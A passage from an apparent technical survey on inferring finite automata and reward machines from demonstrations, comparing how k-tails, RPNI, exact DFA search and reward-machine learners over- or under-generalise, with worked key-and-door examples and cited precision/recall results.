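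Minimizing the number of states selects regularities by how much memory they need, which has little to do with whether they are rules. "No d before the first k" and "no k after the first d" each take three states on their own, and both hold in the two demonstrations, kd and kkd. The first might be a rule that protects the lock from damage, and the second may hold only because the recordings stopped when the door opened, but the demonstrations don't distinguish these cases.

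More demonstrations would help if we knew how the demonstrators would behave without the rule. Suppose that, without a rule, each demonstrator would independently try the door before picking up the key with probability 0.1. The probability that none of thirty demonstrators does so is then about 0.04, so seeing no early tries is good evidence of a rule. If the probability of an early try is only 0.01, the chance of seeing none rises to 0.74, and their absence is very weak evidence. If demonstrators always pick up the key first out of habit, no number of demonstrations will show whether there is a rule.

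Chater and Vitányi, in *‘Ideal learning’ of natural language*, use this kind of evidence in a general reply to Gold. They assume that some computable process, possibly with random inputs, generates the data, so the learner no longer faces a teacher who tries to mislead it. Their ideal learner considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. They prove that the probability this learner gives to impossible continuations, summed over an infinite stream of data, has a finite expected value. Its average rate of overgeneralisation therefore falls to zero, even though it never sees a failure.

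Chater and Vitányi's learner also prefers simple explanations, so a preference for simplicity does not by itself make a learner too permissive. The effect depends on how simplicity is measured. Chater and Vitányi measure how briefly a hypothesis can encode the data, and a hypothesis that allows continuations that never occur needs extra code to specify which ones did. For example, a machine that assigns equal probability to k and d as the first event uses one bit per demonstration to record that it was k. After enough demonstrations, describing an extra state takes fewer bits. By contrast, the number of states in a given DFA stays the same however many demonstrations there are.

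Chater and Vitányi acknowledge that no program can carry out the ideal learner's calculations exactly, and that the theorem doesn't say how much data a particular rule requires. Learning a task raises a further difficulty, because the learner treats whatever the source never produces as ungrammatical. That is reasonable for a language, where speakers' usage largely determines what is correct. But people demonstrating a task may avoid something acceptable, and this learner would eventually turn their habit into a rule.

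The direct way to find out whether a regularity is required is to break it and see whether the task still counts as done. This supplies the missing label, but it can cause unacceptable harm. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* points out that with medical devices or self-driving cars, observing a negative example could mean injuring a patient or hitting a pedestrian.

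## How much excess behaviour has been measured in learned automata?

Researchers usually measure how much a learned automaton wrongly accepts by starting with a known automaton. They generate traces from it, run a learner on those traces and compare the result with the original. Most of these experiments come from software engineering, where the original describes the correct use of a program and the learner receives only correct runs.

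### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of the learned model's traces that the true model accepts, so a learned model that accepts too much has low precision. Recall is the share of the true model's traces that the learned model accepts, and it is low when the learned model rejects too much.

If the key-and-door machine is the true model, the valid traces with three events are kkd, kdk, kdd and dkd. The any-door machine accepts these four and also dkk, ddk and ddd, so for traces of that length its precision is 4/7, or about 57%, and its recall is 100%. The prefix tree for kd and kkd accepts only kkd at that length, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 25%. A machine that accepts every trace ending in d wrongly accepts ddd and wrongly rejects kdk, so its precision and recall are both 75%.

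Most of the languages in these experiments are infinite, so researchers estimate both numbers by generating traces from each model and checking them against the other. The estimates depend on how they generate the traces. If few traces test a particular constraint, a machine that has lost it can still have high estimated precision.

### Rules that veto merges

Lo and colleagues compared two learners. One was plain k-tails, which merges states whose possible continuations agree for the next few events. The other also checked each merge against rules mined from the traces. Each rule concerns two events, a and b, and says either that whenever a occurs, b occurs later, or that whenever a occurs, b has occurred earlier. The program keeps a rule only if it holds without exception and a occurs at least once for every five traces.

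The program mines 84 rules from just two sessions of the file-server client, one that uploads a file and one that deletes a file. One rule is that an opening delete event always comes before a file deletion. Suppose k-tails would merge the state after the opening upload event with the state after the opening delete event. The program lists the events that can come before and after each state. A file deletion can come after the second state, but no opening delete event comes before the first. The merge would break the rule, so the program rejects it.

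This check is quick but misses some violations, because the lists only show that an event occurs on some path to a state, not on every path. Lo and colleagues also describe a slower check that finds every violation, but they used the quick one in their experiments, where it added between 4% and 12% to the learning time.

Many of the 84 rules probably hold only because there were just two sessions. Under one of them, for example, a client that stores a file always appends to a file later. A veto based on such a rule could make the machine too strict, so the experiments had to test whether the gain in precision lowered recall.

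### Results with and without the rules

The first experiment used existing models of three real systems: the X11 windowing library, the file-server client for the version-control system CVS, and a set of IBM WebSphere business processes. For each model, Lo and colleagues generated enough traces to use every transition at least twice and averaged the results over 25 sets of traces. The second experiment used 100 random models of each of four sizes, with at most three transitions out of each state. In the third, they recorded 15 runs of jlGUI, an MP3 player with about 12,000 lines of code, and compared the learned machines with a specification they had written by hand.

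| True model | Precision, k-tails | Precision, with rules | Recall, k-tails | Recall, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X11 library | 0.873 | 0.905 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CVS client | 0.169 | 1.000 | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| WebSphere processes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Random, 20 states | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Random, 30 states | 0.456 | 0.609 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| Random, 40 states | 0.377 | 0.496 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
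| Random, 50 states | 0.251 | 0.361 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| jlGUI player | 0.579 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the CVS client, about five in six of the traces generated by the plain k-tails machine were wrong. The mined rules removed all of these errors without lowering recall, because they connect events that are too far apart for k-tails to compare. On the WebSphere processes, plain k-tails already had perfect precision, presumably because the next few events were enough to separate any histories that needed separating. The amount of overgeneralisation therefore varies enormously from one system to another.

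With random models, precision fell as the models grew, even though the larger ones came with more data (about 15,600 events for 50 states, against 1,600 for 20). The rules helped less here, which Lo and colleagues attribute to random models having few relations between distant events for the program to mine. In the 50-state group, the rules blocked at least one merge in 53 of the 100 models, and precision in those models rose from 0.197 to 0.404. The published averages imply a precision of about 0.31 for the other 47, where the rules blocked no merges. Most of the errors in the large random models therefore broke none of the rules that the program had found.

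The accidental rules did little harm. Even among the random models where the rules blocked merges, average recall fell by at most 0.002. A rule has to hold in every trace, and few accidental patterns hold across thousands of events.

The errors of plain k-tails are almost entirely on the permissive side, except on the WebSphere processes, where the only measured error is a recall just short of perfect. The inclusion theorem partly explains this, because merging can't lose a recorded run. But recall also counts correct runs that nobody recorded, which the theorem doesn't cover. At least in the first experiment, recall was high partly because the traces used every transition of the true model and so covered nearly everything the system could do.

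### When the recordings come from real programs

Recordings of software in ordinary use are less thorough. In *Automatic Mining of Specifications from Invocation Traces and Method Invariants*, Krka, Brun and Medvidovic learned models of nine open-source libraries from the calls that eight real applications made to them. The k-tails models were already highly precise, and their bigger problem was leaving out correct behaviour.

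Krka and colleagues illustrate this with a small stack library. In their sample traces, the call that reads the top item always comes after a call that checks whether the stack is empty. The library doesn't require this check, but the k-tails model does, because every sample trace includes it. In the same example, a bad merge makes the model too permissive. With k = 2, the learner merges a state of a stack that can hold nothing with a state of a stack that can hold one item, so the resulting model lets a stack lose its capacity during a run.

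Krka and colleagues used invariants to recover the missing behaviour. Invariants are conditions on a program's internal variables, such as "the number of items never exceeds the capacity". A learner can use them to infer which calls are possible in a given state, even if no application made those calls. Building the initial model from invariants raised recall by 41% on average and precision by only 4%. Krka and colleagues warn that simulated traces are more controlled than real ones and may misrepresent how well a learner performs.

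That warning applies to most of the table above. If the recordings cover the true model, as simulated traces can, the errors that merging can still introduce are mostly permissive. If they cover only what a few applications do, the learned model may be too strict even after a lot of merging, because some correct behaviour cannot be reproduced by any combination of recorded steps.

### Does adding states remove the excess?

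In the k-tails rule, k controls the size of the machine, because a larger k means fewer merges. Busany, Maoz and Yulazari, in *Size and Accuracy in Model Inference*, show the effect with a log of five sessions and 18 different events. In one session the user lists files and then makes a directory. In two others the user changes directory, lists files and then does something else. With k = 1, the learner merges the states just before "list files", so the machine accepts traces in which the user changes directory, lists files and makes a directory, a sequence that no session contains. With k = 2, the machine excludes that sequence but has 31 states instead of 21.

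The direction of this result follows from the inclusion theorem. Two states that agree on the next two events also agree on the next one, so the 21-state machine is a quotient of the 31-state machine and must accept everything the larger machine does.

Busany and colleagues then show that most of the ten extra states were unnecessary. Their method, mk-Tails, lets an engineer choose a different k for different events. With k = 2 around "list files" and k = 1 everywhere else, the machine has 22 states, one more than with k = 1 throughout, and still excludes the sequence.

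Across 16 logs, fewer than 1% of the traces that Busany and colleagues sampled from k = 1 machines appeared in the log. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 0.169 for the CVS client, because Busany and colleagues counted a trace as an error if it was missing from the log, even if the real system would allow it. They chose this measure because they assume that a larger k gives a more accurate model of the log, but they don't assume the same about the system behind it.

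Cho and colleagues tested learned machines on new runs of AI agents, although they too had no true model to compare with. On a set of airline customer-service runs, raising k from 1 to 2 increased the k-tails machine from 38 states to 732. The share of events it could follow in held-out runs fell from 97% to 77%. The larger machine was too strict, because agents had actually produced those runs.

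A larger machine can be more permissive than a smaller one when neither is a quotient of the other. On web-browsing runs, Cho and colleagues' 25-state machine accepted 0.02% of shuffled runs, while a 382-state machine from their implementation of RPNI accepted 75%. (Without failures, the standard RPNI algorithm would merge everything into one state, but their implementation merges much less.) RPNI's merges must have caused the excess, because the prefix tree accepts almost nothing that the 25-state machine rejects.

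Cho and colleagues also altered single steps in real runs, which is a harder test than shuffling. Their small machines were worst at rejecting runs with a missing step. For telecom customer-service runs, the machine accepted 39% of those with one event deleted. Some of these may be harmless, because a shortened run can be valid. But leaving out the key is also a deletion, so a machine that accepts runs with missing steps can lose this kind of constraint.

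### Exact learners on held-out traces

None of the learners discussed so far searches for the smallest consistent automaton. Radu (2025) proves in *A theoretical analysis of optimal and heuristic methods for DFA learning* that such a learner always returns a one-state automaton if the data contain only successes, so testing one usefully requires failures as well.

The measurements come from three bachelor theses at Delft University of Technology, all from June 2025. They compare exact search with EDSM (evidence-driven state merging), a fast method that starts with the merges best supported by the labels and doesn't guarantee the smallest automaton. In each thesis, the learner trains on part of the labelled traces and classifies the rest.

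Pieters (2025), in *Testing The Performance Of Minimal Models Trained On Sparse Data*, drew 100 labelled traces from each of several random automata with three to ten states. The smallest consistent DFA usually classified the held-out traces better than the DFA learned by EDSM, which did better in only two cases. In a related experiment, 84 of the smallest DFAs classified every held-out trace correctly, but 11 of those 84 still accepted a different language from the automaton that had produced the traces.

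Hristodorescu (2025), in *DFA Learning*, compared the exact learner with EDSM on true automata of 9 to 13 states. Half of the traces were successes. With half of the training data, the exact learner classified 94% to 97% of the held-out traces correctly, depending on how Hristodorescu chose the half, while EDSM reached 80.6% with all of the training data. With a quarter of the data, the exact learner's accuracy fell to between 60% and 69%, not far above the 50% that a one-state machine would get.

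Chirov (2025), in *Chaining Heuristic and Exact Methods for DFA Identification*, worked with larger automata of about 50 states. Exact search alone was too slow at this size, so EDSM made the early merges and an exact solver completed the search. The resulting automata are smaller than EDSM's but may not be the smallest possible, because the solver has to keep the states EDSM has already settled on. The reduction in size did not consistently improve test scores. On the five sparsest datasets, the average size fell from about 29 states to 26, while the average test score rose only from 0.48 to 0.50. Both sizes are far below the true 50 states, as one would expect if learners add states only when the labels force them to.

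When a learner has enough labelled failures, the smallest automaton tends to be a good choice, and the theses give no reason to prefer a larger one. But their results don't show whether its remaining mistakes are mostly permissive. Pieters and Hristodorescu report accuracy, which counts false acceptances and false rejections equally. Chirov combines the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected into one score, and doesn't report them separately.

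One of Pieters's results puts a lower limit on the false acceptances. The true automata had ten states, two of them accepting, and 20% of the traces were successes. The smallest consistent DFAs classified 68.2% of held-out traces correctly, whereas a machine that rejected everything would have scored 80%. Even if the DFAs had rejected every success, that would account for only 20 of the 31.8 percentage points of error. The other 11.8 points must be failures that they accepted, so they accepted at least about 15% of all failures. Exact learners can therefore accept many failures even when most of their training data are failures. The true rate could be much higher than 15%, and the accuracy figure doesn't show whether the DFAs misclassified a larger share of the failures or of the successes.

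For the key-and-door task, it is easy to count the two kinds of error by hand. If the recordings stop at success, so that the empty trace, k and kk count as failures, four two-state machines fit the demonstrations kd and kkd. Measured on three-event traces against the key-and-door machine, they score as follows:

| Smallest machine accepts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| every trace with a d | 57% | 100% |
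| every trace that ends in d | 75% | 75% |
| every trace with an odd number of d's | 50% | 50% |
| every trace that ends in an odd number of d's | 67% | 50% |

All four wrongly accept ddd, in which nobody takes the key. But three of the four also reject traces that should succeed, so exact search doesn't show the one-sided pattern of the k-tails experiments, even in this tiny case. A larger test would give several learners the same labels and count false acceptances and false rejections separately. One of those learners would minimise the language instead of the number of states, as Bordais and Neider's does.

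For reward machines, no published study appears to report precision and recall against a known true machine. The results of such a study would depend heavily on the choice of test traces. Parac and colleagues point out that an agent already exploiting a learned machine mostly produces traces close to the best route. It may reach the goal by a single path and record hardly any incomplete attempts or dead ends. Test traces from the same agent would also contain few of these failures, so a machine that wrongly rewards a dead end could still get a perfect score.

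## When is the smallest automaton stricter than its rivals?

Three of the four smallest machines for the key-and-door demonstrations reject traces that should succeed, so having few states does not by itself make a machine permissive. Sometimes the smallest consistent DFA accepts a strict subset of the traces the correct one accepts. Such cases are easy to construct, because swapping the accept and reject labels turns any example of an overly permissive smallest machine into an example of an overly strict one.

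### Swapping the labels

In a complete DFA, every trace leads to exactly one state. Swapping the accepting and non-accepting states therefore gives a complement that accepts exactly the traces the original rejects and has the same number of states. A complete DFA fits the recorded successes P and failures N exactly when its complement fits the data with N as successes and P as failures. The smallest complete DFAs for (P, N) are therefore the complements of the smallest ones for (N, P).

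Swapping also reverses inclusion. If A accepts everything that B accepts and more, then the swapped A accepts less than the swapped B.

For the demonstrations kd and kkd, with ε, k and kk as failures, one of the smallest DFAs is the any-door machine, which is too permissive. Now suppose that k arms a burglar alarm and d still opens the door. The alarm goes off only if someone opens the door after arming it, and all other traces are harmless. The log records kd and kkd as incidents and ε, k and kk as harmless. These are the same labels with success and failure exchanged, so one of the smallest DFAs accepts exactly the traces without a d. It forbids opening the door even when the alarm is not armed. Four of the eight three-event traces are harmless (kkk, dkk, ddk and ddd), but this machine accepts only kkk, so its precision at that length is 100% and its recall is 25%.

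The symmetry also holds across all machines of a given size. For each arrangement of transitions between n states, there are 2ⁿ ways to choose which states accept. A trace ends in one state, and half of those choices make that state accepting. So for any trace, exactly half of the n-state DFAs accept it. With two events, for example, there are 64 complete two-state DFAs, and 32 of them accept kd.

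So state count alone doesn't favor permissive machines. Any general argument that small machines accept too much would also show that they accept too little if the labels were swapped. If small machines err in one direction, the cause must be the labels or how the learner handles unlabeled traces.

### A stricter machine with fewer states

The smallest example uses a single event, a. Suppose ε and aa succeed and a fails. One state cannot both accept and reject, so the machine needs at least two. With two states, the start state accepts, the first a leads to the rejecting state, and the second a must lead back to the start. Only one two-state machine fits, and it accepts every even number of a's.

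The rule "anything except a single a" fits the same labels and accepts more strings, including aaa, but it needs three states: one for no a's, one for exactly one, and one for two or more. The third state marks that the exception has passed. An isolated exception can therefore require more states than a rule that repeats forever.

Dupont and Miclet note that a learner that uses simplicity as its criterion of generality will look for the smallest consistent DFA. If "more general" means accepting more traces, this example shows that such a learner can pick the less general of two machines.

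The same thing happens with later exceptions. Suppose that exactly three a's fail, every other number succeeds, and the data label everything up to four a's. The correct DFA has five states, but four are enough to fit the labels. Three four-state machines do so, and in each of them the fourth a leads back to an earlier state:

- One rejects 3, 5, 7, … a's.
- One rejects 3, 6, 9, … a's.
- One rejects 3, 7, 11, … a's.

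All three reject infinitely many traces that should succeed. Labeling six a's and seven a's as successes would rule them all out. When a machine is too strict, the training data is missing successes, whereas the data for the overly permissive key-and-door machines was missing failures.

Whether the repeating rule is wrong depends on the domain. Von Berg and Aichernig use a car alarm in which one event locks or unlocks the car and another opens or closes the door. After an even number of lock events, the car is back in its original condition, so counting in twos is correct. They build this into one of their learners, which does not merge two states if the number of lock events or door events is even in one and odd in the other.

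In the key-and-door task, a learner can infer such a toggle where none exists. Suppose the only demonstration is kd, with ε and k labelled as unfinished and d alone labelled as failing. By enumeration, 54 three-state DFAs fit these labels, and no smaller DFA does. The correct machine is one of the 54, but 30 of them reject kkd. In 18 of those 30, the second k leads back to the start state, as if reaching for the key again put it back. Adding the second demonstration, kkd, with its unfinished prefix kk, leaves only the 18 machines counted earlier, all of which accept one or more k's before the door.

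### Six machines of the same size

Several machines often tie for the smallest size, and they can differ widely in how much they accept. Suppose the events are a and x, the traces a and aa succeed, and the trace x fails. No one-state DFA fits these traces, but exactly six two-state DFAs do.

If the start state accepts, a must loop there and x must lead to the other state. Each of the two transitions out of that other state can go to either state, which gives four machines. If the start state rejects, x must loop there and a must lead to the accepting state. A second a must stay in the accepting state, because aa succeeds. Only the transition on x from that state can go to either state, which gives two more machines.

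| Machine accepts | Three-event traces accepted, out of 8 | Transitions that change state |
|---|---|---|
| traces with no x | 1 | 1 |
| traces with an even number of x's | 4 | 2 |
| traces that end in a, and the empty trace | 4 | 2 |
| traces that end in a | 4 | 2 |
| traces that end in an even number of x's, possibly none | 5 | 3 |
| traces that contain an a | 7 | 1 |

On average they accept about 4.2 of the eight traces. The other five machines also accept every trace the first machine accepts, except the empty trace.

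In the office task from Toro Icarte and colleagues, a might stand for delivering coffee and x for breaking a decoration. The first machine rejects any episode with a broken decoration, while under the last, one delivered coffee makes up for any number of broken decorations. Both have two states, so a learner that uses a solver to find any smallest DFA may get either, depending on the solver's search order.

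Some learners use additional criteria that could break the tie. Shvo, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Sequence Classification via Discrete Optimization*, learn DFAs that classify traces by the behaviour they show. They limit the number of states and penalise transitions between different states, which favours self-loops. They combine this penalty with a reward for reaching states that the machine never leaves, and report that the combination generalises much better on their data. *Unsupervised Automata Learning via Discrete Optimization* (2023) includes an optional preference for self-loops to make the machines easier to read.

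Preferring machines that ignore events leaves only the first and last machines in the table, the strictest and the most permissive. Each has a single transition that changes state, on the first x in one machine and the first a in the other, and ignores everything after that. This preference is therefore as neutral between strict and permissive machines as a preference for few states.

A different option in *Unsupervised Automata Learning via Discrete Optimization* requires the machine to have a sink state, a non-accepting state with only self-loops. Only the first machine has one, so a learner with this requirement would return that machine, which is the strictest of the six.

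### Why the errors are usually permissive

Since state count favors neither permissive nor strict errors, the mostly permissive errors of k-tails and similar learners must have another source. One is that their data consist mostly or entirely of successes. When every label is a success, the smallest DFA has one state and accepts everything, whatever the history. When every label is a failure, it also has one state but rejects everything. For example, if the burglar-alarm log recorded only the two incidents and not the uneventful moments before them, the smallest DFA would forbid every action, including doing nothing.

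If an automaton accepts nothing, an agent trained on it never earns a reward, so somebody will probably notice the error. The error is likely harder to notice when the automaton accepts everything, because the agent gets a perfect score whatever it does. This may be one reason why complaints about small automata concentrate on permissiveness.

The balance of positive and negative examples also matters when a learner is allowed to misclassify some of its data. Shvo and colleagues train one DFA for each kind of behaviour and treat the traces of every other kind as negative examples. In their office example, an agent can have any of six goals. If the goals are equally common, a DFA that rejects everything misclassifies a sixth of the traces, while one that accepts everything misclassifies five sixths. A learner that minimises errors therefore favours rejection when it has too few states to separate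 the goals.

Their treatment of unfinished traces can make the smallest automaton more permissive. They want the classifier to recognise a goal as early as possible, so they also label every prefix of a positive trace as positive. In the key-and-door data, ε, k and kk would then be successes, and an automaton with one accepting state would fit all the data. If the learner instead labels those prefixes as unfinished, the same recordings need at least two states.

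Strictness also depends on what acceptance means. Suppose a DFA recognises intrusions into a computer network, one of the uses Shvo and colleagues have in mind. If it accepts too many traces, it will raise false alarms, and a system that blocks whatever the DFA accepts will be too strict towards legitimate users.

Permissive errors also come from the rule that a merged block accepts if any of its members does. In a prefix tree built only from successes, a non-accepting state usually means only that no recording stopped there. If such a state is merged with an accepting one, the automaton accepts sequences that end there, even though no recording shows that they succeed. A learner given only successes has no real alternative, because a block that rejected whenever one member was non-accepting could reject a recorded demonstration.

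Von Berg and Aichernig's library treats the labels "accept" and "reject" alike. It treats a DFA as a Moore machine, an automaton with an output attached to each state, and uses the labels as outputs. The library does not merge states with different outputs. If ε, k and kk are labelled "reject", it cannot merge the state after k with the accepting state after kd. This rule prevents the machine from contradicting the labels, but d has no label, so the library can still merge the start state with the state after k. The machine then accepts d without a preceding k.

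If a learner builds its tree from failures and accepts every trace it does not recognise as a failure, merging states makes the automaton stricter rather than more permissive. Suppose the earlier file and connection recordings are both failures. The merge that crossed them now makes the automaton forbid two more traces, although nobody saw either one fail.

### What a missing transition means

Merging never creates a transition that the recordings do not contain, so it usually leaves some states without a transition for every event. Someone has to decide what happens when one of the missing events arrives. Rumpe (2014), in *A Note on Semantics*, distinguishes three answers. The machine may ignore the event, producing no output and staying in the same state. The event may cause chaos, after which anything can happen, including a crash. Or the designer may have left the behaviour open, so that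 nothing is forbidden. The last two have the same mathematical meaning, and Rumpe considers them suitable for specifications, while ignoring the event suits programs.

Luthmann, Mennicke and Lochau (2015), in *Towards an I/O Conformance Testing Theory for Software Product Lines*, give constructions for handling missing inputs. Their "angelic completion" adds a self-loop for each missing input, so the machine ignores it. Their "chaotic completion" sends missing inputs to a new error state, which the machine never leaves and in which it produces no further output. Despite the name, this is nearly the opposite of Rumpe's chaos, which permits any output. In a DFA, if the error state is non-accepting, every word that reaches it is rejected. The textbook account in *An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010) uses this construction to make an automaton complete without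 changing its language.

The choice can matter more than any merge. The prefix tree for kd and kkd has five states and many gaps. With no merging at all, it accepts the following:

| On a missing transition | Accepted language | Three-event traces accepted, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| reject the trace | kd and kkd | 1 |
| ignore the event | every trace with a k somewhere before a d | 4 |
| accept whatever follows | everything except ε, k and kk | 8 |

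In any partial DFA, each of these conventions accepts every trace that the one above it accepts. They can differ only on traces that reach a missing transition. The first convention rejects all such traces, the third accepts them all, and the second may accept or reject each one.

The middle row is the key-and-door machine. Merging could not produce that machine from these two demonstrations, but ignoring unknown events does. The machine is correct for the lenient version of the task but too permissive for the strict version, because it ignores an early d instead of rejecting the trace. Rejecting at every gap preserves the rule "no door before the key", but also rules out kkkd. The strict task needs a machine that rejects an early d and ignores a third k, so neither convention is right at every gap.

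These conventions also change how many states a constraint adds. As a complete DFA, the strict key-and-door machine has four states, one of them dead. If a missing transition means rejection, the machine can omit the transition on d from the start state and needs only three states. The lenient machine has three states under either convention. Minimizing the number of states therefore favors the lenient version when the learner counts the states of complete DFAs, but not when it counts those of partial DFAs.

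The complement symmetry doesn't hold for partial DFAs that reject at a missing transition, because a trace that reaches one is still rejected after accepting and non-accepting states are swapped. With two events, k and d, there are eight one-state partial DFAs, because each event either loops or has no transition and the state either accepts or doesn't. Four of them accept ε, two accept k, and only one accepts kd. Under this convention, small machines tend to reject, and the tendency grows with the number of different events in a trace.

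An event such as breaking a decoration may appear in none of the recordings. A complete one-state DFA that accepts the demonstrations must allow this event, because the event can only lead back to the accepting state. A partial one-state DFA can include or omit the event without changing the number of states. A merging learner always omits it, so whether the agent may break decorations then depends only on how missing transitions are interpreted.

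Work on reward machines often chooses to ignore such events. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (2022) describes machines that represent a trace by its key events and ignore everything else. In *ARM-FM* (2025), foundation models write the reward machines, and the prescribed format includes an "else" transition that leads back to the same state. It also lists only the rewards that differ from zero. If the model forgets to mention decorations, breaking one changes nothing and costs nothing. (If it forgets to mention a success, that success earns nothing either, so a reward machine's defaults can also make it too strict.)

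Other designs need fewer extra states to forbid something. ISA, the method of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, starts every automaton with a rejecting state, so a rule that breaking a decoration ends the task in failure adds no states, though the rule about the key still adds one.

A learner can also use a written specification to fill the gaps. The method in *LTL Reactive Synthesis with a Few Hints* (2023) takes example traces and a specification of what the machine must always do. It first merges states of the prefix tree, then chooses an output and a next state for each remaining gap, adding states where necessary, so that the finished machine satisfies the specification. This method can enforce a constraint that no recording violates, but only if the specification includes it.

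### Automata with a third verdict

An ordinary DFA has to accept or reject every trace, even when the data contain no information about it. In *DFAMiner*, Dell'Erba, Li and Schewe (2024) define a three-valued DFA as one whose states are each accepting, rejecting or don't-care. It neither accepts nor rejects a trace that ends in a don't-care state. Alquezar and Sanfeliu called such machines "unbiased" in 1995.

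A don't-care state differs from an unfinished task. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* also sorts traces into three groups: those that reach the goal, those that fail and those that are incomplete. But the learner has observed the incomplete traces, and they are evidence that the machine should not accept yet, whereas "don't care" means there is no observation.

Dell'Erba and colleagues' tool learns in two steps. It first builds the smallest three-valued DFA that gives the correct verdict on every labelled trace and "don't care" on all others. This step merges two states only if they give the same verdict on every continuation, counting "don't care" as a separate verdict. It therefore adds no successes or failures, but it can greatly reduce the number of states. On one benchmark with five events and traces of length ten, the prefix tree has 3,369,694 states and the smallest three-valued DFA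 has 747.

In the second step, a solver looks for the smallest ordinary DFA that agrees with all the accepting and rejecting verdicts. It treats both kinds of label alike, but it has to replace every "don't care" with accept or reject. All the generalisation and all the errors happen in this step.

The six machines that tied for smallest earlier show how much freedom this leaves. The data label three of the fifteen traces with at most three events. Of the other twelve, all six machines accept aaa and reject xxx, but they disagree on each of the remaining ten. A cautious learner could leave those ten undecided and ask for labels, but it would have no verdict on them until the labels arrived.

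A learner that must give a verdict for every trace fills these blanks by treating different histories as the same. When two histories share a state, the label on any continuation of one also applies to the same continuation of the other. In the key-and-door task, the histories ε and k share a state. Because kd succeeds, the machine also accepts d, which makes it too permissive. The same two histories share a state in the burglar-alarm task, but there kd is an incident, so the machine forbids d and is too strict. Minimising the number of states favours ignoring history in both tasks. The labels determine which verdict carries over from one history to another, and where no transition exists, the convention for gaps determines the verdict.

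## Do reward machines, which output a reward at every step, behave differently?

Merging two states of a DFA means that the histories leading to them are either both accepted or both rejected. In a reward machine, merging gives those histories the same rewards, which may be positive, zero or negative. A small reward machine therefore loses information about history just as a small DFA does, but the rewards it outputs can be too low as easily as too high.

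### When two states can merge

A learner of reward machines also starts from a prefix tree, with the recorded rewards on its transitions. The notation kd → (0, 1) means a recording in which the reward was 0 for k and 1 for d. The tree for kd → (0, 1) and kkd → (0, 0, 1) has five states, and both of its transitions on d output a reward of 1.

Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues (2021), in *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness*, study such trees for Mealy machines in general. They call two states apart if the tree contains the same continuation from both, with different outputs, and prove that such states can never correspond to the same state of the true machine. So two states can merge only if every continuation recorded from both earns the same rewards from each. In the key-and-door tree, the start state and the state after k share two continuations, k and kd, and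 each earns the same rewards from both states, so they are not apart. If someone also records d → (0), they become apart, because d earns 0 from the start state and 1 from the state after k.

Two states can pass this test and still fail to merge, because one merge can force others. Suppose the data are only kkd → (0, 0, 1) and d → (0). The start state and the state after k share a single continuation, k, which earns 0 from both. But merging them makes k a loop, so the state after kk must merge with them too, and d earned 1 there but 0 at the start. The learner therefore has to check the whole merged machine. *LTL Reactive Synthesis with a Few Hints* includes this check in its definition of a valid merge, which requires that wherever two states in a block both have a transition for an event, the outputs match and the next states share a block.

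The rule treats a missing continuation as missing information, so the state after the last event of a recording conflicts with no other state and can join any block. The k-tails rule, however, doesn't match a state that has no continuations with one that has some. In *Learning Moore Machines from Input-Output Traces*, Giantamidis and Tripakis (2016) ran k-tails on a sample that contained enough information to identify the true machine. For every k above zero, k-tails kept eight states, which they call excessive and attribute to this restriction.

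A DFA learner must also check that it doesn't merge an accepting state with one that the data label as rejecting, because each verdict belongs to a state. Reward machines attach rewards to transitions instead, so the state after a success can merge with the start state. Von Berg and Aichernig's library has a single setting that switches between these two merge tests.

### What a merge adds

Vaandrager and colleagues treat a missing transition as a lack of knowledge. They prove that when a tree maps onto a smaller machine, the machine keeps every output in the tree and can add outputs only for traces where the tree had none. This is the inclusion theorem for pairs of a trace and its reward sequence, rather than for accepted traces. Xu and colleagues accordingly describe the goal of their merging algorithm, RPNI-RM, as fewer states but more input-output behaviours.

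If a DFA learner treats missing transitions as rejections, merging states can add accepted strings but never remove them. In a reward machine, the output added by a merge may be a positive reward, zero or a penalty.

Merging the whole key-and-door tree gives a one-state machine that outputs 0 for k and 1 for d. The tree specified a reward for the last event of only four of the fourteen traces with one to three events (k, kk, kd and kkd), so the machine makes ten new predictions. It predicts 0 for the five traces that end in k, and all five predictions are correct. It predicts 1 for the five that end in d, but only the prediction for dkd is correct, and only in the lenient version of the task. The wrong predictions are all too high because d always earned 1 in the recordings.

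Some transitions may still be missing after the last merge. RPNI-RM sends them to a sink state, where the output is "fixed but arbitrary". If that output is 0, the agent can get no reward after an unfamiliar event, and if it is 1, the agent gets a reward at every later step. Giantamidis and Tripakis add self-loops instead. Their machines attach outputs to states, so an unfamiliar event right after a success produces the success output again. Corazza and colleagues' machines also use self-loops for missing transitions, but these always output 0.

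### The key-and-door task, one reward trace at a time

The table shows how the smallest reward machine grows as recordings accumulate. The last column gives the size of the smallest DFA that matches the same labels on all prefixes and rejects ε. The number of fitting machines is calculated assuming that every reward is 0 or 1.

| Recordings | States in the smallest reward machine | Machines of that size that fit | States in the smallest DFA |
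|---|---|---|---|
| kd → (0, 1) and kkd → (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| the same, and d → (0) | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| the same, and dkd → (0, 0, 0) | 3 | 36 | 4 |

With the two demonstrations alone, the smallest machine pays for d whether or not anyone has the key.

The recording d → (0) forces a second state, because d must earn 0 at the start and 1 after k. The data determine every reward in the two-state machine and both transitions on k, but not where d leads from either state, so four machines fit the data. If d leads from the start to the state after k, a failed try at the door counts as taking the key, and dd earns (0, 1). All four machines reward dkd.

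The strict version of the task requires dkd → (0, 0, 0). This forces a third state, because the continuation kd earns no reward after an early d but ends in a reward both from the start and after k. Only 3 of the 36 three-state machines give no reward on every trace that begins with d, and eighteen of the 36 reward the second d in dd. Adding two more traces, dkkd → (0, 0, 0, 0) and ddkd → (0, 0, 0, 0), eliminates all but those 3. The DFA needed four extra labels to reach the same point, but two of those were for dk and dd, which are prefixes that these reward traces already label.

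The DFA needs one more state at each stage because it has to store success in a state. It rejects ε, so it needs an accepting state separate from its start state. A reward machine has no output for the empty trace. If the DFA had no label for ε either, its start state could also be its accepting state in the later stages, and the counts would be 2, 2 and 3.

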